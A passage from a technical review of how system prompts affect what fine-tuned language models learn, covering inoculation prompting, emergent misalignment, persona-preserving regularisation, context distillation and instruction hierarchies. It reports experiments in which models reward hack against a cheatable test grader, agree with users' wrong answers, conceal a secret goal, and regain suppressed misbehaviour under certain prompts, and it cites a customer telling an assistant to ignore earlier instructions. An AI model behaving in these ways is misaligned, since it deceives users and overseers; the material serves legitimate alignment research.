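where B(s′; s) is the rate at which a model trained under s shows the behaviour when it runs under s′. The average leaves out prompts that explicitly request the behaviour. In one experiment, models trained to mention goblins did so in 63.8% of replies under their training prompts and in 0.4% under other prompts, so Δ = 63.8 − 0.4 = 63.4 points. In a second version, which began with goblin training under no system prompt, the rates were 72.8% and 68.0%, so Δ = 4.8. A low Δ can also mean that the training failed and the behaviour is rare everywhere, so the number needs reading together with the rates.

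The main experiment covered 120 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of two base models (Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B), four behaviours and 15 training prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", personas such as a competitor, an angel and an amnesiac, and the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt.

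Before any fine-tuning, the researchers ran each model on 10,000 web texts under every prompt and averaged the vectors at the last input token. They call this average the prompt's persona vector. A prompt's distance from the default is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their persona vectors, averaged over a band of middle layers.

Prompts further from the default gave narrower behaviours. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness for Qwen and a third for Llama. Zhao and colleagues treat distance as a guide to which prompts will confine a behaviour more, not to how far a given behaviour will spread.

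The result matters most for generic prompts. After being trained to reward hack under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen hacked in 69.0% of cases under that prompt and in 69.5% under others. This fits Usama and Chang's finding that such minimal prompts change very few layers. When a prompt changes so few layers, training under it is nearly the same as training with no prompt.

### Where the behaviour sits, and what an earlier round of training does

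Like Usama and Chang, Zhao and colleagues used patching to find out which parts of the context a trained behaviour depends on. They replaced the fine-tuned models' vectors with the original model's, one layer at a time, either at the system prompt and user header or at the assistant header, the tokens that open every reply.

Replacing the vectors at the system prompt reduced narrow behaviours more than replacing those at the assistant header, while the reverse was true for broad behaviours. In the model that learned reward hacking under the helpful-assistant prompt, replacing the header's vectors at layer 16 reduced hacking from 72% to 46%. The header's tokens occur in every conversation, so a behaviour tied to them would have a wide scope. But the header's vectors also contain information from the system prompt, because later positions attend to earlier ones, so this result does not isolate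 a default persona.

To test what would happen if a prompt moved closer to the default, which correlations and patching cannot show, the researchers trained some models in two stages, first with no system prompt and then with a persona prompt. The table gives the results when both stages taught the same behaviour. The rate before each slash is under the second stage's training prompt, and the rate after it is under other prompts.

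| Behaviour | Second stage only | Narrowness | Both stages | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblin mentions | 63.8% / 0.4% | 63.4 | 72.8% / 68.0% | 4.8 |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | 67.1% / 46.1% | 21.0 | 77.5% / 70.8% | 6.7 |
| Reward hacking | 78.0% / 27.0% | 51.0 | 76.8% / 71.0% | 5.8 |

Much of the drop in narrowness is unsurprising, because the first stage alone had already put goblins in 46.4% of replies under other prompts. The second stage still raised this to 68.0%, whereas the same training on a fresh model left it at 0.4%. Pairs of different behaviours provide better evidence. After goblin training without a prompt, the narrowness of agreeing with wrong answers fell from 20.7 to 7.4, even though the first stage had not taught that behaviour. A company that fine-tunes one model several times could therefore find that a prompt no longer confines new habits as it used to.

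Zhao and colleagues also deliberately moved prompts towards the default by training a model, under a persona prompt, to continue 8,000 web texts as it would have with no system prompt. When they then trained a new behaviour under that persona prompt, its narrowness fell in all nine combinations they tried. For reward hacking under the Nerdy sentence, narrowness fell from 18.5 to −0.1.

Distance from the default does not fully explain how widely goblin mentions spread. The procedure cut the Nerdy sentence's distance from the default by 94%, but the narrowness of goblin mentions only fell from 61.9 to 51.3. When the researchers instead moved the sentence towards the competitor persona, it ended up further from the default than when they moved it towards the amnesiac persona, yet goblin mentions spread more widely.

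A simpler explanation does not involve personas. A model trained to answer the same way with and without a prompt has learned to ignore the prompt, so later training with it has the same effect as training without it. More generally, a behaviour might spread from one prompt to another to the extent that the two put the model in similar internal states, with no special role for the default. To separate the two accounts, a study could test whether a behaviour spreads between two prompts that are close to each other but far from the default.

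### Asking for a behaviour in order to suppress it

Suppose a dataset teaches a useful skill along with a bad habit. In inoculation prompting, the trainer edits the training examples to include an instruction that asks for the bad habit, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The model then shows the habit less than it would have if it had been trained without the instruction.

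Two groups published the method in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model also answered unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish. When the training examples included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish.", the model replied in English when tested without that prompt, but still often used capitals.

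The same group tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour in three datasets, while the models kept the narrow habit each dataset taught. The prompt even worked for a dataset of odd tastes in art and music, which contains nothing obviously evil.

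Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on small open models in four settings: training on code written to pass only the visible tests, on restaurant ratings with a misleading pattern, on maths replies that always agreed with the user, and on toxic Reddit replies. Prompts that drew more of the bad behaviour from the untrained model usually inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This pattern did not hold for one pretrained model that did not obey the instruction in the first place. The method was also sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct." reduced the agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

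Wichers and colleagues also sketch a mathematical account. Let T be the rate of a trait in the untrained model without any special prompt, Tₛ its rate in the same model under the inoculation prompt, and T* the rate that training aims for. After training under the prompt, the rate without it should be

T + k(T* − Tₛ)

The bracket is the change that training still has to make. The factor k is the share of this change that carries over to conversations without the prompt. Suppose a model agrees with wrong answers 10% of the time, and the training data push it towards 90%:

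| Prompt during training | Rate it elicits before training | Rate without it afterwards, k = 1 | Same, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the trait | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Asks for agreement | 70% | 30% | 20% |

A prompt can lead to a low rate in two ways. It can make the behaviour unsurprising, so training changes little, or it can confine the change, which makes k small. Both groups favour the first explanation. In a toy experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues estimated k from 32 combinations of traits and prompts. It was close to 1, though a little lower for large changes. If that held generally, an inoculation prompt would mainly reduce how much a model learns and would do little to narrow the scope of what it learns.

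The formula also predicts that, as a side effect, training will teach less of a desired trait if the prompt already elicits it. In the same toy experiment, asking for brief replies prevented the model from learning brevity but not playfulness, while asking for playful replies also prevented it from learning empathy, since playful replies tend to be empathetic.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that the second explanation accounts for part of the results. They found that training with a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep a trait from appearing when that prompt is absent, even if the trainer wants to preserve the trait. Rephrasing the inoculation prompt from example to example reduces this effect.

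But a fixed prompt alone cannot explain the published results. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo that closely resembled a working inoculation prompt but did not mention the flaw in the code, and it failed to prevent emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues got much worse results from unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English." Arbitrary prompts also differ in how well they confine a behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on risky financial advice with a meaningless session number as the system prompt. With that number, 57.1% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 48.8% under other prompts. When the training prompt was an unusual persona, the figures were 67.0% and 27.7%. So k seems to vary with the prompt, and both mechanisms probably contribute.

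### Two honesty prompts with opposite effects

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found in *Spilling the Beans* that a prompt asking for a good trait only sometimes reduces how much of it the model learns. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the assistant answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether its answer was right. The training carried over to a very different situation, in which a system prompt gave the model a secret goal, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline, and told it to keep the goal confidential. When questioned, the fine-tuned model usually admitted to having a secret goal, while the original model denied it.

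The researchers then repeated the training with different system prompts and measured how many details of the secret goal the model revealed in four tasks. A prompt that told the model to admit factual errors reduced the transfer, as inoculation predicts, and the model revealed nothing in two tasks. With a prompt that gave it a persona of uncompromising honesty, the model revealed more details in two tasks. A prompt that forbade admitting errors should have made the training more surprising and strengthened the transfer most, but it had only a small effect, and the model revealed more in one task.

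The prompt's generality does not explain the difference, because the very general "malicious, evil assistant" prompt suppressed a broad trait in Tan and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues conclude that using system prompts to control how training generalises probably needs tuning case by case. Their experiment covered only one fine-tuned model family and four tasks, so it provides little evidence about what to expect in a given case.

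### Suppressed behaviour can return under other prompts

A model that rarely shows a trained behaviour without a system prompt may still show it with one. Tan and colleagues noticed that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back broad misbehaviour in a model they had inoculated.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied the problem systematically in *Conditional misalignment*. In one experiment they trained GPT-4.1 on question-and-answer pairs that match Hitler's biography, under the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Models trained without this prompt gave their name as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in the training format. Without a system prompt, seven of ten inoculated models did so in at most 1% of replies. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was near 100%. It was also substantial under "Never adopt any unexpected characters",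 which has the opposite meaning. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the behaviour returned only under prompts very close to it.

Mixing harmless data into training can also leave misalignment that standard tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned in standard tests, but 22.3% were when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. The harmless chat looked nothing like coding tasks, so it did little to prevent misaligned answers in contexts that resembled code.

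A prompt that asks for malice may produce some even in a model that never had the bad training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) points out that a proper test has to subtract this effect. Dubiński and colleagues ran such a test and found that prompts like "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." led to misaligned answers only in the inoculated models.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied what makes a prompt bring the behaviour back. Their inoculated Qwen2.5 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Across many other prompts, the rate rose with how closely the model's hidden-state vectors just before the reply resembled those from inoculated training. The rank correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity between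 the prompts' texts. For a second behaviour, writing in capitals, vector similarity again predicted the results well, but text similarity did not. These are correlations in one model family, but they fit the simpler account that a behaviour spreads between similar internal states, whether or not either state is the default persona.

Two changes to the training data made the inoculation prompt less likely to bring the trait back, though neither removed the effect. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 misbehaved under the prompt in 21.6% of cases after training on another model's replies, but in 11.6% after training on its own. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that pairing the prompt with some clean replies during training also weakened the effect substantially.

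### Holding the default in place

In the toy model, the way to stop a habit from spreading was to add training data without the prompt. Zhao and colleagues do this with an extra term in the loss, which they call persona-preserving regularisation:

loss = task loss under s + average KL( p(· | default, x; θ₀) ‖ p(· | default, x; θ) )

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. θ₀ is the original weights and x is an input. The first term trains the model to show the behaviour under the training prompt, and the second penalises any change in its replies under the default prompt.

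They tested this by training under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt from which behaviours otherwise spread widely. In Qwen3-4B, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, and reward hacking fell from 69.5% to 10.7%. Both remained at least as common under the training prompt. The penalty applied only to the default prompt, but it also reduced the spread to persona prompts that the training never used, which is some of the better evidence for a shared component. Mixing in replies that the original model wrote under the default prompt worked about as well, so a developer who can't change the loss could get a similar result by adding such examples to the training file.

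Reinforcement learning experiments used a related penalty with a grader that the model could cheat. The grader called run_tests() and accepted any version of the function that ran without an error, including one the model had written itself that tested nothing. The table shows ranges across four system prompts, one of which told the model not to hack.

| Training method | Reward hacking | Correct solutions |
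|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.3–43.3% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 41.8–54.7% | 43.3–45.4% |
| With an ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 38.9–42.0% |
| With inoculation prompting | 23.3–45.1% | 37.8–40.0% |
| With persona-preserving regularisation | 0–0.2% | 42.7–45.1% |

After standard training, the model hacked in 53.6% of cases even under the prompt that forbade it. The regulariser cut hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% and kept the gain in accuracy. The ordinary penalty, which holds the model near its starting point under the training prompt, also stopped the hacking but lost most of that gain. The two penalties differ in accuracy by only a few points, with three training runs each, and some of these differences are within the spread between runs.

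Hacking also disappeared under the training prompt, so in this experiment the regulariser seems to have kept the model from learning to hack rather than confining the behaviour to that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made hacking less likely everywhere, so the model rarely tried it and the reward had little to reinforce. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples demonstrate the behaviour directly, and the model learns it despite the penalty.

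The poor result for inoculation comes from testing a single prompt. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in production reinforcement learning, but that research measured whether hacking leads to wider misbehaviour, not how often the model hacks.

Nobody has yet shown that the regulariser works on a model of the size that companies deploy. Zhao and colleagues tested it on models with four and eight billion weights and on three behaviours: goblin mentions, reward hacking and the misaligned answers that follow training on risky financial advice. All the contexts they used were fixed system prompts. In a deployed product, the context that triggers a trained habit may also build up over many turns or come from a document, which makes it much harder to say which contexts count as training contexts.

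## Training a prompt's effect into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to answer without a prompt as it would have answered with it. Developers who use it want the behaviour to appear without the prompt, whereas the goblins in ChatGPT spread beyond their prompt by accident. They usually do this because a system prompt takes up room in the context window and adds computation to every conversation, although storing and reusing the prompt's vectors saves some of that computation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* that the business rules in such prompts can already reach about 50,000 tokens.

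### Why training on the prompt's text is not enough

Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt teaches it to produce text like the prompt, which is different from acting on it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, illustrate the difference with the list of numbers from 1 to 63. With the list in its context, a language model predicts with near certainty that 64 comes next, and then 65. They also fine-tuned models on the list and tested them without it. These models counted with high confidence once a sequence was under way, but never learned to start at 64.

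If C is the prompt and X is the text that follows, prompting gives p(X | C), while fine-tuning on C moves p(X) towards text that resembles C. A model fine-tuned on "Never promise a refund" would become more likely to write that sentence, but it might still promise refunds.

Another shortcut is to train on good replies with the prompt in place and then remove the prompt. Shin, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Prompt Internalization*, tried this with Llama 3 8B on three tasks in which the model operates a computer or a website. Without the prompt, the trained model scored zero on all three. A model trained with the prompt in only half of the examples reached 57% to 76% of the prompted model's score. The prompts were long and distinctive, so this fits the earlier finding that what a model learns under such prompts tends to appear only when they are present.

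### The teacher and the student

Context distillation starts with two copies of one model. The teacher sees the system prompt s, and its weights θ₀ stay fixed. The student sees only the user's message x, and training changes its weights θ. In the basic version, the procedure is:

1. Collect user messages. They need no model answers.
2. Put the prompt before each message and let the teacher write a reply y.
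3. Record the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position in the reply.
4. Run the student on the same message and reply, without the prompt.
5. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss is the average, over all messages and positions, of

KL( p(· | s, x, earlier tokens; θ₀) ‖ p(· | x, earlier tokens; θ) )

The kitchenware shop would not have to write example replies, because the teacher produces them from the shop's prompt. The student also gets more information from each position than in supervised fine-tuning, which uses only the one token in the example. Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary would take a lot of memory, so Askell and colleagues kept the 50 most likely tokens at each position and treated the rest as a single category.

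### Forward and reverse KL

For two distributions P and Q over the same options,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

The order matters. With the teacher first, researchers call it forward KL, and with the student first, reverse KL. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and the reply can open in only three ways:

| Opening | Teacher, with the prompt | Student, before training |
|---|---|---|
| "Our staff decide on refunds." | 0.80 | 0.30 |
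| "Let me look up your order." | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| "We will refund you." | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Forward KL = 0.80 ln(0.80/0.30) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.40) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.30) = 0.785 − 0.147 − 0.090 = 0.548

Reverse KL = 0.30 ln(0.30/0.80) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.15) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.05) = −0.294 + 0.392 + 0.538 = 0.636

Both KL values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The largest term in the forward KL comes from the first opening, which has a high probability under the teacher and a lower one under the student. The largest term in the reverse KL comes from the promise of a refund, which is far more probable under the student than under the teacher.

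Both measures are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters when an exact match is out of reach. Compare two imperfect students:

| | Staff decide | Look up order | Promise refund | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad student | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.118 | 0.162 |
| Narrow student | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.229 | 0.131 |

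Forward KL favours the broad student, which gives a fair probability to everything the teacher might write. Reverse KL favours the narrow one, which concentrates on the teacher's most likely reply and rarely produces replies the teacher is unlikely to write. The shop would probably prefer the narrow student because it promises a refund only 1% of the time. But that student also almost never offers to look up orders, which could be a loss for some customers. A perfect copy of the teacher would still promise a refund in 5% of cases, because distillation also copies the prompt's failures.

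### Early results

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2021 for pretrained models with no chat training. Their 4,600-word prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They ran it through a model with 52 billion weights and trained models of several sizes on the resulting probabilities. Distillation reduced toxic output about as much as the prompt did. People who compared replies from the two versions preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence of a small loss in quality. Distillation's advantage over fine-tuning on the prompt's text shrank considerably when the researchers also gave the fine-tuned model a short prompt.

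Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) generalised this method in *Learning by Distilling Context*. In their version, the student can see a shorter prompt instead of none, and the trainer can remove the teacher's written reasoning so that the student learns to give the answer directly.

| What the teacher had and the student lacked | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions with examples (word overlap with the reference answer) | 43.4 | 9.0 | 34.7 |
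| Eight examples of database queries (% exactly right) | 28.2 | 0.3 | 27.9 |
| Written working for sums of up to eight digits (% correct) | 93 | 0 | 95 |

Distillation preserved about three quarters of the benefit of the instructions and nearly all the benefit of the query examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same eight query examples reached only 18.9%. As in the counting example, but this time on a practical task, distilling the effect of reading the examples improved the model more than training on their text.

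### Learning from the student's own replies

In the basic procedure, the student trains on replies the teacher wrote. Once deployed, it has to continue from its own tokens, including its mistakes. With the shop's prompt, the teacher rarely begins a reply with "We will", so the student trains on few examples of what to write after those words. If the student does begin a reply that way, it may well go on to promise a refund.

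Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, published in February 2026, let the student write the practice replies. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student writes a reply without the prompt.
2. The teacher reads the prompt, the message and the student's reply, and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position.
3. The loss is the reverse KL between student and teacher, averaged over the positions in the reply.
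4. The weights change, and the updated student writes the next batch of replies.

If the student writes "We will refund", the teacher's low probability for "refund" at that point directly pushes the student's probability down.

One set of experiments distilled two system prompts, one for multiple-choice medical questions and one for judging whether a statement is harmful. Training took 50 steps of 128 messages each. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

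| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Basic distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Harmfulness, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Harmfulness, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Harmfulness, Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

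In other experiments, a model wrote down lessons from its own attempts at maths problems or simple puzzle games, and Ye and colleagues distilled those notes. On the box-pushing game Sokoban, Qwen3 4B solved 9.4% of puzzles without notes, 48.4% with them and 53.9% after on-policy distillation. The method also damaged other skills less than basic distillation did, with a small Qwen model scoring about four points higher on the medical questions after training on the harmfulness prompt. Keeping the teacher fixed was important for stability. When the teacher changed along with the student, the Sokoban score reached only 18.8%.

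Oddly, the students in the table beat the prompted model they were copying. For the experiments with notes, Ye and colleagues suggest that students benefit from training questions the original model never saw. In those experiments they also saved the model every two steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy, which favours trained models over an untrained one. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran on-policy distillation on the same two tasks with four models and averaged the last three saved versions. In seven of the eight cases, the student without a prompt scored 0.3 to 2.5 points lower than the original model with one. Their prompts differed from those of Ye and colleagues, so the results are not strictly comparable. The share of the prompt's benefit that carried over varied widely. Llama 3.2 3B kept nearly all of it on harmfulness, while Qwen3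 8B ended up slightly below where it had started without a prompt.

The advantage of on-policy training may not last when a developer distils repeatedly. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) reports that training on the teacher's replies was more stable than on-policy training over repeated rounds. It suggests that comments on the student's own attempts can correct single decisions but do not demonstrate a coherent plan from start to finish. However, the researchers kept only the teacher's successful attempts, which could account for some of the stability.

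### A weight change in one pass

All these methods need a new training run for each prompt. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, February 2026) replaces that run with a hypernetwork, a second network that takes a text as input and outputs the weight change.

The weight change has a compact form known as LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

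W′ = W + αBA

Here B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a scaling factor. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W. The pair is called an adapter, which a developer can store separately and remove later.

Charakorn and colleagues trained their hypernetwork on about 3.2 million texts with questions about them. For each text, it produced an adapter for Gemma 2 2B, and training reduced the forward KL between the model with the text in its context and the adapted model without it. The trained hypernetwork can process a new document in a single pass. The table shows results on a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from long documents. Scores are relative to the unmodified model's score when the document, shortened to fit if necessary, is in its context.

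| Method | Relative score | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90% | 40 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86% | 0.2 seconds |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 75% | 465 seconds |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 70% | 73 seconds |

The first row is an upper bound, since nobody knows users' questions in advance. Charakorn and colleagues expect that ordinary distillation would outperform their method if it used hundreds or thousands of generated questions, but it would take much longer. On two other long-document benchmarks, Doc-to-LoRA scored only about half as high as the model that read the text.

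They name safety instructions as a good candidate for this method, but their tests measure recall of facts, and two of the results suggest that instructions would be harder. In one test, they fed the hypernetwork a question instead of a passage, then gave the adapted model only the passage. Its replies contained 59% of the words in the right answers on average, but were so wordy that precision was only 4%. In another, they fed the hypernetwork the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and asked the model unrelated factual questions. The model's score fell from 0.20 to 0.10, while ordinary distillation of the same sentence did no harm. The hypernetwork had trained only on questions related to the text, so it may have learned to treat every question as related. If a shop used it on a refund policy, the model's answers to unrelated questions, such as those about kettles, could get worse.

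### When the prompt comes back

A developer might distil a prompt and later supply it again, perhaps because an old product still sends it. This should make no difference if the model has fully absorbed the prompt, but Wang and colleagues found that it often does harm. They tested 14 combinations of task and model after on-policy distillation. They defined harm as the share of questions that the distilled model got wrong with the prompt, among those it answered correctly without it.

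Putting the prompt back lowered accuracy and caused considerable harm in eight of the 14 cases. Llama 3.2 3B answered 74.8% of the medical questions correctly without the prompt and 65.3% with it, and harm was 15.7%. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, Qwen3 4B won 63.8% of games without its hints and 52.6% with them, and harm was 41.2%. Some of the harm in the games is noise, because the model picked its moves partly at random, so on a second try it would have lost some games it had won, even without the hints. The medical test had no such randomness.

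In most of the remaining cases, the prompt still helped, which suggests that the student had absorbed only part of it. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) also compares models before and after training, with and without the context, and likewise finds that the amount absorbed varies with the task and the size of the model.

Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to the loss, which trains the student's replies without the prompt but does not constrain its replies with the prompt. The effects of the training and the prompt may also add up, though they did not test this. If training has already made a model cautious about refunds, the prompt might make it so cautious that it avoids the subject altogether.

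Their remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term to the loss:

loss = distillation loss + β KL( p(· | x; θ), held fixed ‖ p(· | s, x; θ) )

The new term pulls the student's replies with the prompt towards its replies without it. "Held fixed" means this term adjusts only the replies with the prompt. The KL divergence also limits how much the prompt can change any outcome. If its average over whole replies is K, the probability of a correct answer changes by at most √(K/2) on average. When K is 0.02, the average change is at most ten percentage points.

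Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 cases, and by an average of 7.2 points across all 14. For Llama 3.2 3B on the medical questions, harm fell from 15.7% to 1.6%, and accuracy with the prompt rose from 65.3% to 75.3%. Anchoring made performance worse where the prompt was still useful. A smaller Qwen model's win rate on the frozen lake with hints fell from 86.5% to 70.1%. Each result comes from a single training run.

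Anchoring trains a model to disregard one particular prompt. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the model also disregards an edited version of that prompt, which a developer would send after changing a policy.

### What the shop loses when its refund policy changes

Suppose the shop has distilled its prompt and now decides to let the assistant promise a refund for any item under 20 euros that arrives broken. The shop could add this rule to a system prompt in one sentence, but the distilled model has no such text to edit.

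The student may not even have learned all of the old policy. It learned from the teacher's behaviour and never saw the prompt, so it may have missed any rule that no practice message triggered. Shin and colleagues tried to fix this by also training the student to write out the prompt and explain why its reply should change. The student's score rose from 71% to 82% of the teacher's on a web browsing task and from 66% to 82% on a shopping task. On a third task it rose from 92% to 100%, but the difference was only two cases out of 144.

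One of the shop's three options is to go back to the original weights and write the new policy in a system prompt. This works immediately if the shop kept those weights or if the distilled change is an adapter it can remove, but it loses the savings from distillation. The shop also has to remove the whole adapter, even if it only wants to remove the refund rule.

It can also keep the distilled model and put the new policy in a prompt on top. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, tested this on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that also reads images. They trained it on complicated policies with a mixture of text training, worked examples and reinforcement learning, which goes beyond context distillation. These are the scores, in per cent:

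| Policy | Original model, policy in prompt | Trained, no prompt | Trained, same policy in prompt | Trained, changed policy in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about pictures, in text | 13.2 | 65.9 | 35.2 | 48.7 |
| Rules about pictures, with sample images | 5.7 | 84.7 | 69.9 | 82.7 |
| Rules for choosing tools | 21.5 | 81.1 | 66.8 | 63.0 |

The trained model followed a changed policy far better than the original model followed any policy, but not as well as it followed the policy it was trained on when given no prompt. The old rules are probably not the only reason, because repeating the trained policy in the prompt also lowered the scores, and in the first two rows it lowered them more than changing the policy did. The figures are weak evidence of how often the old ban would override the new permission, because the refund rule is much simpler than these policies, which the original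 model could barely follow.

The third option is to distil again. Snell and colleagues trained a model to link four tasks to numbers, then shuffled the numbers and distilled the new links over the old ones. Afterwards the model scored 70% when given the right number, compared with 81% for a teacher that read the instructions. When each number appeared only with its own kind of practice text, the model relied on the text and still scored 61% when given the wrong number. Mixing the texts reduced this to 16%. The shop's new practice messages should therefore include broken items above and below 20 euros as well as undamaged ones, or the model might learn to promise a refund for anything broken.

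Even then, the new rule could affect neighbouring ones. When Snell and colleagues distilled changes to single facts, the model's score on related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 80% to 48%. The prompted teacher scored only 58% on these, so most of the drop came from the prompt and was passed on to the student. The shop should test the new prompt on expensive items before distilling it.

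The shop may also want to switch the behaviour off in some places, such as the letters in which staff approve refunds. The distilled ban applies there too, because it no longer depends on a prompt. Liu and colleagues partly solve this by giving each policy a short identifier and training the model to apply the policy when the identifier is in the context. This shortened prompts by up to 97.3%. The shop could then leave the identifier out for staff letters, or train a new one when the policy changes. The training data would also need ordinary replies without the identifier, as with any behaviour that should appear only with its training prompt.

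## When system and user instructions conflict

Suppose a kitchenware shop's system prompt forbids the assistant to promise a refund, and a customer writes, "Confirm my refund." The model can't satisfy both instructions, so it has to give one priority. An instruction hierarchy determines which one by ranking the sources of instructions.

Applying such a ranking is a different skill from following instructions. A model may keep the shop's rule as long as customers ask about kettles, and it may confirm refunds without trouble when a system prompt allows them. When the rule and the demand appear together, it can still pick the wrong one. (A model can also break a rule that nobody has challenged, but that is a problem of reliability rather than priority.)

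Suppose the customer insists, first claiming that a colleague has already approved the refund, then telling the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions. Repeating the demand gives it no more authority, since all three messages come from the user. The claim about the colleague is factual, so ranking the instructions can't determine whether it is true. The assistant can't check it, but it can pass the claim on to the staff and let them decide.

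### A rule for narrowing down replies

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, give the ranking a precise form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of source i, counting down from the source with the highest rank. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

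Each source of instructions narrows the set of replies allowed by the sources ranked above it. If a source's instructions would rule out every remaining reply, the model ignores them.

Suppose an assistant can give only four replies, because it can either promise a refund or leave the matter to staff, in English or in French. The shop's rule against promising refunds leaves only the two replies that refer the matter to staff. If the customer asks for French, the assistant can satisfy both the shop and the customer by giving the French one. If the customer demands a refund, neither remaining reply complies, so the assistant follows the shop's rule and ignores the demand.

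The formula works less well when a customer demands a refund and asks for the answer in French. It treats all of a source's instructions as one set, so only a promise of a refund, written in French, would satisfy the customer's instructions. When the model can't promise the refund, it therefore ignores the request for French too. If it considered each instruction separately, it would refuse the refund in French, which is plainly better.

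### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI publishes its ranking, which it calls the chain of command, in the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The levels below come from the version OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier.

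| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | OpenAI only, within the root rules |
| Developer | The developer's messages and some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; for the defaults, also developers |
| User | The user's messages and some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and developers; for the defaults, also users |
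| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec, for example on style | Anyone, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages | They do not count as instructions unless a higher level gives them authority |

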